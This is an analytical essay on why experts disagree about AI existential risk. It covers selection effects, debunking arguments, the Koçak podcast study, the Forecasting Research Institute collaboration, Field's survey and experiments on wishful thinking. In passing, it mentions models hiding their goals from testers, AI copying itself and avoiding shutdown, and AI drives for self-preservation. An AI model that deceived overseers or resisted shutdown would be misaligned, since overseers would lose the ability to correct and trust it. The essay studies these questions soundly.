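Two thirds of the people in the field have high estimates, compared with half of the original 400 and none of those who stayed out. If a high estimate is 10% and a low one is 1%, the average is 7% inside the field, 5.5% among all 400 and 1% outside. A survey could therefore find that AI risk researchers' average estimate is seven times as high as other people's, even though nobody's values affected their forecast.

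Outsiders are unrepresentative too. A forecaster who becomes convinced that AI is dangerous may leave general forecasting to work on AI safety, which lowers the average risk estimate among the remaining forecasters. Selection doesn't show that the researchers are wrong, since they may also have learned something by studying the subject, but it does mean that we can't treat a majority inside the field as if it came from a random sample.

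This model also suggests a test. Within the field, only half of the people with high concern for the future have high estimates, but all of those with low concern do, because a high estimate was their only reason to join. Concern and estimates are therefore negatively correlated (−0.5) within the field, although they were unrelated among the original 400. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. If concern for the future were inflating people's estimates, we would instead expect the most concerned researchers to give the highest numbers.

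However, the result depends on how people decide to join the field. Suppose that 10% of those low on both enter, 20% of those high on one and 40% of those high on both. Two thirds of the field still have high estimates, but that share is the same at both levels of concern, so the correlation disappears. If 80% of those high on both enter, the correlation becomes positive, again without any bias. A negative correlation would therefore be good evidence of selection, but a positive one wouldn't prove that values had inflated anyone's forecast.

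Surveys of people who already work on AI, such as Severin Field's survey of AI experts, can't easily separate these explanations. A better study would measure students' values and forecasts before they chose a career, then track who entered the field and whose estimates changed afterwards. If concern and estimates were unrelated at the start, and the most concerned students didn't raise their estimates more than others who saw the same evidence, selection would be the better explanation.

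## Arguments that discredit AI risk beliefs by their origins

Values can affect who studies AI risk and what they look for, but that doesn't mean their conclusions are wrong. Yet critics on both sides often dismiss a belief because of where it came from. Philosophers call this a debunking argument when the critic claims that the belief is unjustified because its cause has no connection with its truth.

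### How debunking works

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the general form:

- **Causal premise:** process X explains why a person believes something.
- **Epistemic premise:** process X doesn't track the truth.
- **Conclusion:** the person's belief is unjustified.

Suppose a woman decides whether AI is dangerous by flipping a coin. The coin flip explains her belief, but the result has nothing to do with whether AI is dangerous. Once she realises this, she should give up the belief unless she finds a better reason for it.

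Debunking can look like the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a claim merely because of how someone came to believe it. Kahane's example is a suggestion that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease. Even if they did, anyone who wants to reject the ideas has to find flaws in Marx's reasons for them. The disease might only have drawn his attention to something he had independent reason to believe, or led him to look for good reasons that then sustained the belief. A debunker has to rule out both possibilities by showing that no process that tracks the truth also contributed to the belief. Finding an irrelevant cause isn't enough, since every belief has one. Kahane notes that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but this doesn't count against relativity.

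Sometimes the cause of a belief is also the reason for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby is called Owen. The memory both explains and supports the belief. Similarly, a researcher who says she began to fear AI after watching a model deceive its testers has given both the origin of her belief and her evidence for it.

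The philosopher Sharon Street made a much broader debunking argument in 2006. Natural selection shaped our values by favouring those that helped our ancestors reproduce. If there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone values, selection would have led us to them only by a remarkable coincidence. Kahane warns that people who use evolution to discredit only their opponents' moral views will have trouble explaining why it doesn't also discredit their own. Forecasts are less vulnerable to this argument, because selection favoured ancestors who judged correctly where predators were. To debunk a forecast about AI, we need to identify a more specific cause of the belief than natural selection.

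### Stories about the worried

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm a16z invests in AI, offered several such causes, including religion, in a 2023 essay for the firm. He wrote that the movement concerned with AI risk "has all the hallmarks of a millenarian apocalypse cult", and that its members sound extreme because "they've whipped themselves into a frenzy", not because they know something others don't. An essay from the US Social Science Research Council describes the usual pattern of millenarian prophecies, in which people are unhappy with a corrupt world, a prophet warns of a cataclysm, and a period of suffering leaves only the worthy before the story reaches its climax.

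Andreessen also attributed AI risk beliefs to money and pride. He wrote that AI safety experts are "paid to be doomers". He suggested that people who build AI call it dangerous because this makes their work sound important, and quoted the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer's remorse over the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin."

Critics on the left describe a different financial motive. Loi and colleagues write that longtermist ethics "conveniently focuses on risks that don't threaten current business models". In their view, a company can look responsible by funding research on superintelligence while avoiding blame for the harm its products do now.

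The most elaborate genealogy comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, movements that mostly expect technology to transform humanity. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute DAIR, summarises their claim that the values behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) are "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". They argue that the people building AGI still hold many of the eugenicists' prejudices and use the language of safety to evade accountability.

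The TESCREAL argument is mainly a claim about why people want to build AGI. If it is right, we may have reason to distrust those people's values, but that doesn't show whether AGI would be dangerous. Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* notes that Gebru and Torres apply the label to both Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky expects AGI to wipe out humanity if anyone builds it with our current understanding, while Andreessen expects AI to be the most beneficial invention in history. If the same tradition produced both forecasts, it can't explain why either man holds his own forecast rather than the other's.

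Torres rejects the whole bundle but is also pessimistic about technology. Brennan quotes Torres as writing that, if advanced technologies keep developing at the current rate, a global catastrophe is "almost certainly a matter of when rather than if". This forecast may be left over from Torres's time as a longtermist, but it clearly doesn't require longtermist values. According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their work, Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can safely build a system whose uses are undefined. That argument doesn't depend on the history of eugenics, and many of the people they criticise would agree with it.

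### Stories about the unworried

People who dismiss the risk have motives too. In a post, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused executives and senior researchers of choosing their words "in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduces the post. If he is right, we should discount what these people say in public, but we couldn't count them as unworried experts, since they are afraid in private.

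Companies may also fear regulation. In *Genius Makers*, the journalist Cade Metz describes a 2014 meeting at which Mark Zuckerberg hoped to persuade Elon Musk to tone down his warnings about AI. Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm. This is good evidence that he had a motive to discourage talk about the risk, but he could still have sincerely thought the warnings were wrong.

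The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has described professional pride and denial from his own experience. He told TIME that it is "very challenging psychologically" to realise that work you thought would be great for humanity "may actually be catastrophic". In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay from the same year, he asks how generally rational colleagues who share humanist values can disagree so strongly about the danger, and uses his own experience to suggest an answer. His account is more credible than most because he is describing his own mind, but it is weaker evidence about his colleagues, who may have examined the same arguments and found them unconvincing.

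### Testing the stories

Arguments of this kind depend first on whether the supposed cause operated at all. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in 2017 that fears of superintelligence come from Silicon Valley, where technologists imagine an AI behaving as ruthlessly as their own companies. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that the worry didn't start there. By his account, Bostrom developed it at Oxford and Yudkowsky in the United States but outside Silicon Valley, and the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before Silicon Valley's tycoons did. If this chronology is right, Chiang's story can't explain the origin of the belief, though it might still explain why the belief later appealed to technologists.

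The religious explanation has a similar weakness, since a resemblance to prophecy doesn't show that religion caused the belief. A doctor follows much the same pattern when telling a smoker that he is already unwell, will get worse and will die unless he changes his ways. To support the causal claim, a critic could look for evidence that people with apocalyptic religious upbringings are more likely to fear AI, or that AI researchers became worried through contact with religious ideas.

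A debunker also has to show that people would hold the belief even if it were false. Andreessen traces the fear of AI to old stories such as Prometheus and Frankenstein, and he presumes that these stories evolved to make us consider the risks of new technologies. But if the fear evolved for that purpose, it probably tracks danger to some extent. It may often arise when there is no danger, so it doesn't show that AI is dangerous, but it gives people more reason to check.

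Changes of mind can help show whether a belief responds to evidence or only to motive. Bengio wasn't worried about losing control of AI for most of his career, and he told TIME that ChatGPT led him to reconsider over several months. His pride in his work gave him a reason to resist this conclusion, so pride can't explain why he reached it. His belief seems to have responded to something about AI, although other scientists' growing alarm could also have influenced him. Knowing what he would have concluded if progress had stalled would be stronger evidence. Researchers could ask people on both sides in advance which results would change their forecasts, then check whether they change them as they said they would. Psychologists have run experiments on whether people expect what they want, but an average effect in a laboratory can't establish what caused one researcher's belief.

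Finally, the belief may have independent support. Kahane distinguishes whether someone's belief *is* justified from whether it *could* be. A researcher may have adopted a high p(doom) to please her friends, in which case her confidence was unjustified when she formed it. If she later reads a sound argument for the same estimate and comes to believe it for that reason, her original motive no longer discredits the belief. A critic would have to show that her wish to please her friends also distorted her judgement of the argument.

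### Reversing the story

Many of these stories are easy to vary. With a small change, the same cause explains the opposite belief.

| Supposed cause | Told against the worried | Told against the unworried |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Safety researchers would lose their grants if AI turned out to be safe | Executives would lose sales if customers thought AI was deadly |
| Pride | Builders want their work to seem powerful enough to end the world | Builders can't bear to think that their work is harmful |
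| Group loyalty | Safety researchers copy their friends' fears | Engineers copy their colleagues' confidence |
| Regulation | Large companies want rules that keep out smaller rivals | Companies want to avoid rules altogether |
| Religion | Believers expect an apocalypse | Believers expect a paradise |

Andreessen takes his definition of millenarianism from Wikipedia, and it begins with the belief in a coming transformation of society "after which all things will be changed". That belief fits his own essay at least as well as his opponents, since he thinks AI may save the world and calls its spread a moral obligation. If the resemblance discredits their forecast, it also discredits his. Kahane notes that, in general, both sides of a dispute can be open to debunking. If every story in the table were true, neither side's confidence would be justified, and we would have to return to the evidence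 about AI.

However, being able to reverse a story doesn't prove that the two motives are equally strong. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Anthropic's public share sale could value it at $2 trillion. That is far more than anyone spends on AI safety grants, so financial motives are probably stronger inside AI companies than among the charities and academics who study the risk. But it is unclear which belief those motives encourage, because people disagree about whether talk of extinction makes an AI company more or less valuable.

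### Beliefs held against interest

One way around this problem is to look for people whose statements go against their own interests. Courts sometimes accept second-hand reports of such statements, on the theory that people rarely make them unless they believe them. Coxon seems to be a good example. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, notes that Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, so he can't profit from them if his warning raises the company's value.

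His sacrifice is strong evidence that he means what he says, but weaker evidence that he is right, since members of apocalyptic cults have also given away their possessions. The sacrifice counts against the explanation that he holds his belief for money, but not against the explanation that he holds it out of group loyalty.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is a more ambiguous case. He supported Coxon's warning while still working for the company, and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". This looks like a statement against interest, because few companies want investors to hear from staff that a future product could kill everyone.

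Critics reply that warnings can also serve a company, because they make the technology sound powerful, which raises valuations, and invite regulation that protects the largest companies from competition. Axios reports that many people read Hubinger's post, which came only weeks before the share sale, as either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) adds that when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up AI, critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing".

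The marketing story explains why a company might exaggerate how powerful its AI will be, but it doesn't explain as well why the company would admit that nobody knows how to control it. A company that wanted only favourable regulation would take a large risk by telling the public that its product might kill everyone, since the public might demand a ban. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed one for superintelligence. Whether a belief is "against interest" also depends on whose interest we mean, because employees' interests can differ from their employer's. Hubinger's statement may have been bad for Anthropic but good for its alignment team, which will find it easier to get money and staff if people think alignment is unsolved.

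A belief is harder to attribute to self-interest when people with different interests share it. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor. Anthropic's share sale can't easily explain his view. But Hinton and Hubinger have read many of the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the number independently.

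### What a successful debunking achieves

Most people can't check claims about unreleased AI models, so they have to decide whose word to trust. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, examines how we use debunking to reject what others tell us by attributing biases to them.

Suppose a reader has a credence of 20% that AI poses a serious risk, which is odds of 1 to 4. The head of safety at an AI company then announces that the risk is serious. The reader thinks someone in that job would be 80% likely to say this if it were true and 80% likely to say it if it were false, because alarm brings in money either way. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the announcement is if the risk is serious than if it isn't, is 0.8/0.8, or 1. Her new odds are

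1/4 × 1 = 1/4,

so her credence should stay at 20%. If she had already raised it to 50% because she trusted the announcement, she should go back to 20%. She shouldn't go any lower, because a biased warning that AI is dangerous isn't evidence that AI is safe. To lower her credence, she would have to think that the warning was more likely if AI was safe than if it was dangerous.

Complete debunkings like this one are probably rare. If the head of safety would be 90% likely to give the warning when the risk was serious and 60% likely when it wasn't, the ratio would be 1.5, and the reader's credence should rise to about 27%. A motive to exaggerate makes testimony less informative, but the testimony is worthless only if the person would be equally likely to give it whatever the facts were.

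Suppose the head of safety also publishes an experiment in which models hid their goals from testers, and the reader thinks this result is three times as likely if the risk is serious as if it isn't. Even if she ignores the announcement, her odds should rise from 1/4 to 3/4, a credence of about 43%. The motive for publishing doesn't change this, as long as she can check the experiment and the company isn't hiding others that found nothing.

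Debunking therefore weakens a claim most when the only support for it is the speaker's word. Forlini's main complaint is that Coxon's post contained no proof or specific examples, which leaves readers with little to assess except Coxon's honesty and his access to the people he described. Andreessen accepts that arguments need their own answer when he writes that it "isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives". He then argues that AI is only mathematics and code, and so can't want to kill anyone. His investments don't make that argument wrong, and his opponents have to answer it by showing that a system could pursue harmful goals without being alive.

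A p(doom) is more vulnerable to debunking than the arguments behind it. Kahane observes that debunking matters most where people have no further reasons to give and rely on intuition. An argument might show that a superintelligence could escape human control, but choosing a p(doom) of 10% rather than 1% or 50% usually takes a good deal of personal judgement. If we learned that loyalty or money had shaped Hubinger's judgement, we could reasonably ignore his 10%. We would still need to find out whether anyone has a workable plan for aligning a superintelligence, and how dangerous it would be to build one without such a plan.

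## Whether AI risk disputes are about values or about forecasts

Critics who blame a forecast on money, pride or loyalty are making a claim about what caused it. That is a separate question from what people disagree about, which is easier to study. Evidence about AI should in principle help to settle the dispute between optimists and pessimists if they want the same things but expect different outcomes, but it won't if they expect the same outcomes and disagree about how good or bad those would be.

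### What podcast guests disagree about

Koçak and colleagues analysed almost every episode of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026 and found 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects. Of these, 209 were about existential risk (87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral).

Their language models then compared optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from other speakers, most of whom had never debated each other. A pair counted as a disagreement only if nobody could consistently hold both conclusions, and 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs on existential risk passed this test. Within each pair, the models searched for premises that contradicted each other. They labeled a contradiction a root if it didn't depend on any other, and a derivative if settling a root would remove it.

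Guests might disagree about causes often only because they talk about causes often. Koçak and colleagues therefore compared the share of disagreements that involved each kind of premise with that kind's share of all premises (in brackets in the table). Definitions make up the rest.

| Kind of premise | Existential risk | Jobs | AI companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
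| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Fact | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Valuation | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 33.4% (25.6%) |

All the figures are for roots except the 33.4%, which also includes derivative disagreements.

On existential risk, causal claims and forecasts account for about two thirds of the roots of disagreement. Valuations account for only 11.1%, and guests disagreed about values less often than they invoked them. The 7,526 pairs are far from independent because they come from fewer than 200 conclusions, but the shortfall in valuations remains when the analysis allows for this (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 7.9 percentage points). Optimists and pessimists discussing the same topic used a similar mix of premises, so the pessimists weren't relying more heavily on moral appeals.

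The debate about jobs is even more about forecasts, mainly whether AI will create new work to replace the old, as earlier technologies did. But a single dispute can mix forecasts and values. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will spread widely and whether the labour market will recover without help, which are causal questions. Economic data alone could not settle their other two disagreements, which are about whether the change is desirable if it threatens social stability, and whether the people it harms should get urgent help even if it benefits people on average.

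Values matter most in the debate about AI companionship. The study calls this "S-risk", for social relationships, although the term usually means a risk of suffering on a vast scale. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, argues that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute her measurements, but he thinks real human company is better. More data on loneliness wouldn't resolve their disagreement, which is about whether feeling less lonely is enough.

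This comparison supports the finding on existential risk, since it suggests that the method can detect value disagreements when speakers express them. But the companionship debate contains only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, and its excess of value disagreements could be due to chance.

### LeCun against Yampolskiy

The models found seven contradictions, three of them root contradictions, between Yann LeCun's argument that the risks are manageable and Roman Yampolskiy's argument that permanent safety is impossible to guarantee.

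The first root is a forecast. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, so that engineers can build systems as smart as a cat and add guardrails as they progress. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep improving, modify themselves and come into contact with malicious people. Four other contradictions depend on this one:

- whether step-by-step guardrails can keep AI safe;
- whether anyone can guarantee that an AI will obey them;
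- whether better systems are also easier to control;
- whether AI is more like a turbojet, which engineers made safer over decades of refinement, or a perpetual motion machine, which nobody can build.

The second root is the causal question of whether good AIs could defeat rogue ones before the damage became irreversible. The third, which the models labelled factual, is whether the history of countermeasures is evidence about a catastrophe that nobody can recover from. In both, a claim of LeCun's conflicts with Yampolskiy's premise that existential risks allow no second chance, so the two may be less independent than counting them separately suggests.

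Because LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, Koçak and colleagues conclude that their values don't clash. But the two men could still disagree about how small a chance of extinction is acceptable. If both put the chance of losing control of AI at 0.1%, LeCun could still call the risk manageable and Yampolskiy could say that nobody had guaranteed safety.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites Yampolskiy's estimate of a 99% chance of existential catastrophe and LeCun's view that the chance is effectively zero. The gap between their forecasts is enough to explain why they disagree about what to do. They may also tolerate different levels of risk, but this would be hard to detect while the gap is so large.

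### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration on AI risk, in which 22 people with opposing views worked together to find out why they disagreed. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about the risk. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. *Risk Analysis* published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

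Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued on a forum and held video calls in which they summarised each other's views. The sceptics' median forecast of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussions didn't cause all of this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three cited how governments and the public were responding to AI.

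The two sides could summarise each other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap. They agreed that AI would probably surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected important tasks to keep requiring people, robots to improve more slowly than software, and society to adopt new systems slowly.

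Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of harms over a thousand years. These were human extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. The groups gave these median probabilities that AI would cause at least one of them:

| Period | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
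| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

(Medians for separate periods needn't add up to the median for the whole.)

Much of the disagreement therefore concerns when things will go wrong. But part of the agreement comes from combining outcomes as different as extinction and widespread unhappiness. The concerned group's median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 32%, while the sceptics' was 1%.

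### Slow change and long chains

Some of the disagreement wasn't specific to AI. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started by observing that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as people did to large mammals on most continents. The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, which the concerned group gave more weight.

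Each side thought the other's preferred outcome required a long chain of unlikely events. Suppose extinction requires five things to go wrong, and each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of extinction is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. But if *survival* requires five things to go right, with the same chances, the chance of survival is about 3% and that of extinction is about 97%. A forecaster's choice between these two descriptions can change the forecast far more than any single probability in the chain.

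These starting points aren't moral premises. Someone can care deeply about future generations, or only about people now alive, whether they expect slow change or sudden upheaval. The sceptics' low forecasts probably didn't come from indifference to extinction either. Several sceptics described their own forecasts as worryingly high, and one said that "a 1% risk is a high risk". When participants listed the best arguments for concern, sceptics were much more likely than the concerned group to include the need for caution about unlikely but terrible outcomes.

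The groups also trusted different people. Sceptics would have learned more about the risk from superforecasters becoming worried than from the answer to any other question in the study. For the concerned group, one of the most informative events would have been well-known alignment researchers halving their risk estimates, but this wouldn't have changed the median sceptic's forecast.

Rosenberg and colleagues hoped to find cruxes, questions whose answers would move one or both sides. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

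Careful reasoners can see the same evidence and still fail to converge, so persistent disagreement doesn't show that people were protecting beliefs they wanted to hold. Suppose one person thinks there is a 25% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe and another thinks there is a 0.1% chance. Both then see evidence that is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. The first should move to 77% and the second to 1%. They are now further apart in percentage points, though both updated correctly. To find out whether values influenced their forecasts, we would need to know why their starting estimates differed.

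Rosenberg and colleagues don't claim to know why the concerned participants and the sceptics disagreed. They suggest that knowledge of AI, professional training, personality and social incentives may all have contributed, and they don't rule out motivated reasoning, in which people weigh evidence in a way that favours the conclusion they want. None of their four main hypotheses concerned moral values. Their recruitment also makes values hard to separate from forecasts, because the concerned participants came largely through Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and the effective altruism community. If these participants cared more about the distant future than the sceptics did, the study couldn't show whether that raised their forecasts.

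### Tools and agents

Field surveyed a broader group, emailing 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine learning papers. Of the 111 who responded, two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements about AI on a five-point scale, read a short passage, and rated the statements again.

Respondents' answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to think that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The clusters therefore differ mostly in what they expect AI to be like. Overall,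 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned, even though 43% thought people overstated the risks.

Respondents who knew more about safety research tended to be more concerned about AI risk. Only 15% of those who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AIs more capable than their overseers, agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as survival, were less likely to think people overstated the risks. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

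Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But people may read about AI safety because they are already worried. The ten or so safety researchers may also account for much of the link between knowing the research and worrying about AI. They knew the terms best and were by far the most doubtful about turning AI off, and most came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Reading a passage about AI risk changed people's answers slightly at most, but this is weak evidence against Field's suggestion because a few pages can't replace familiarity with the research.

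When someone wants artificial general intelligence built depends on what they expect it to do. Anyone who expects to lose control of it has a good reason to want it later or never, whatever their values. This complicates one result that seems to connect values with forecasts. Respondents who wanted society to build it soon gave an average rating of 3.4 out of 5 to the statement that we can always turn AI off, while those who never wanted it built gave 1.8.

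The survey's most clearly moral statement was that some AIs may have a welfare we should care about. Field found that agreement with it had little connection with people's other beliefs. This counts against the simple view that moral outlook determines forecasts, although concern for AI welfare is a different value from concern for future generations. A better survey question would state the risk and ask only whether it is acceptable, for example whether a 1% chance of extinction is worth taking for cures that would save 100 million lives. The answers could then show that people with very different forecasts have the same values.

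Only 87 of the people Field contacted, fewer than one in ten, reached the last third of the survey. People with strong views about AI safety may have been more willing to take part, which could make the two clusters look more distinct than they are among experts in general.

### What a dispute is about and what causes it

All three studies suggest that arguments about AI risk are mainly about what will happen and why. But differences in values can still cause a dispute that is entirely about forecasts.

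Suppose that two researchers each start with a credence of 50% that a model is dangerous. They read ten experiments of equal quality. Five suggest danger, and each should double the odds that the model is dangerous. Five suggest safety, and each should halve them. Someone who counted all ten would stay at 50%. The first researcher fears a catastrophe, examines the reassuring results more harshly, and dismisses two of them as flawed. Her odds are

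2⁵/2³ = 4,

which is a credence of 80%. The second fears losing the benefits of AI, dismisses two of the alarming results instead, and ends up at 20%.

If these researchers debated on a podcast, they would argue about whether four experiments were sound. They would discuss facts, causal claims and forecasts without voicing any disagreement about values, even though their values had caused the whole difference between their estimates of 80% and 20%.

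Koçak and colleagues consider the objection that their method could mistake silence about values for agreement. They reply that their models recover premises that speakers leave unstated, including the many implicit valuations. This answers part of the objection, because the models supply the premises an argument needs, on the assumption that the speaker means it to be coherent. They could therefore recover the unstated premise that extinction is bad from an argument for banning superintelligence. But the first researcher's argument that an experiment was flawed is complete without her fear of catastrophe, so the models would have no missing premise to supply. The models also worked from summaries that kept a guest's ethical beliefs only if the guest had used them to support a view about AI.

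Their second reply is that the adversarial collaboration reached the same conclusion, even though months of discussion gave participants ample opportunity to voice unstated values. Eight weeks of debate would probably expose a moral premise that someone needed for an argument. It is less likely to expose a motive that participants don't know they have, and Rosenberg and colleagues left open the possibility of such motives. Koçak and colleagues avoid any claim about why speakers argue as they do.

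The 11.1% figure may also be inaccurate. Two language models did each stage of the work separately, and a third made the final decision. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but this doesn't show that the models correctly identified contradictory premises or root disagreements. The models also counted standards of evidence as valuations, including Marc Andreessen's premise that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, so the share of disagreements about *moral* values may be lower than 11.1%. But the podcast favours scientific and technical discussion, so its guests may argue about values less than legislators or religious leaders would.

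Different forecasts can also cause what sounds like a moral dispute. In a debate over banning superintelligence, one legislator might talk about freedom and another about duties to future generations, even though both would support the ban if the chance of extinction were 10% and oppose it if the chance were 0.1%. If one believes the higher figure and the other the lower, they disagree about the ban because of their forecasts, even though their speeches are about values. They could discover this by asking each other what probability would change their minds.

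It is harder to tell whether values have shaped a forecast, because people may not know what they would have believed if they had wanted something else. To find out, researchers would have to vary what people stand to gain or lose while giving them the same evidence, and none of these three studies did that.

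## Whether wanting or fearing an outcome shifts its forecast

Since the early 1950s, psychologists have run experiments to test for desirability bias, or wishful thinking, in which people judge an outcome more likely because they want it. The experiments change what people stand to gain or lose from an outcome while keeping the evidence the same. This bias is one kind of motivated reasoning, and there is good evidence for motivated reasoning in general. People who do badly on a test, for example, tend to think it less valid. But that opinion may never be clearly checked, whereas a forecaster knows that events could prove her wrong. Krizan and Windschitl, in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, therefore treat wishful forecasting as a separate question.

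### Why hopes and expectations go together

Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Sports fans and professional investment managers show the same pattern. Krizan and Windschitl give two possible explanations besides wishful thinking. One is reverse causation, since some voters come to support whoever they expect to win. The other is that the same information can affect both preferences and forecasts. A voter who learns that a candidate is thoughtful may like the candidate more and also expect other voters to do so.

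Field found that respondents who wanted artificial general intelligence soon also tended to be more confident that we can always turn AI off. Their confidence may have led them to want it soon, or seeing models shut down reliably may have increased both their desire and their confidence.

People can also affect some of the outcomes they forecast. A runner who badly wants to win will train harder, so she is right to rate her chances higher than if she didn't care. An alignment researcher's hope of solving the problem may make a solution slightly more likely. To avoid this, Krizan and Windschitl reviewed only experiments in which participants had no control over the outcome.

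### Predicting a card

Most of these experiments used cards. *The desirability bias in predictions* (Windschitl, Smith and colleagues, 2010) reports one of the most careful, in which 15 students saw 30 decks of ten cards. Each deck had two kinds of card, such as four marked Z and six marked Y. A computer told the student whether a Z would earn them a dollar, cost them a dollar or make no difference. Their prediction of the draw didn't affect this payment, but a correct prediction earned them another 25 cents. The experimenter who drew the card didn't know what it was worth, so couldn't hint at the answer.

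The students predicted the card with the money attached 68.7% of the time when it would earn them a dollar, 50% when it would make no difference and 38% when it would cost them a dollar. The effect was largest when the deck contained five cards of each kind.

Krizan and Windschitl (2009), in *Wishful Thinking about the Future*, summarise the 30 experiments they had found by 2007. The effect of wanting an outcome on people's forecasts depended heavily on what the experimenters asked.

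| Event | What people gave | Studies | Average effect of desire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of chance | Yes-or-no prediction | 14 | Odds of predicting the outcome 2.26 times as high |
| Game of chance | Probability or confidence | 9 | 0.01 standard deviations |
| Natural event, such as a contest | Probability | 7 | 0.20 standard deviations |
| Natural event, such as a contest | Yes-or-no prediction | 0 | Unknown |

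Wanting a card to come up clearly affected whether people predicted it, but had essentially no effect on how probable they said it was. Windschitl and colleagues explain this as biased guessing. If a deck has five cards of each kind, a student has no reason to predict one kind over the other, so she picks the one she wants, while still knowing that the chance is 50%.

To test this explanation, they attached the same payments to the answers to trivia questions, such as whether a blue whale or a lion is louder. If desire distorted how people weigh evidence, it should have had at least as much effect here, because a vague memory about whales is easier to distort than a count of cards. But students chose an answer 57.9% of the time when they wanted it to be true and 52.3% when they didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. A clear bias appeared only on questions so hard that students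 mostly had to guess, such as whether Paris first had a police force in 1667 or 1676, where the figures were 48.3% and 30.8%. This fits the biased-guessing explanation, although the bias on the hardest questions wasn't significantly larger than on the others.

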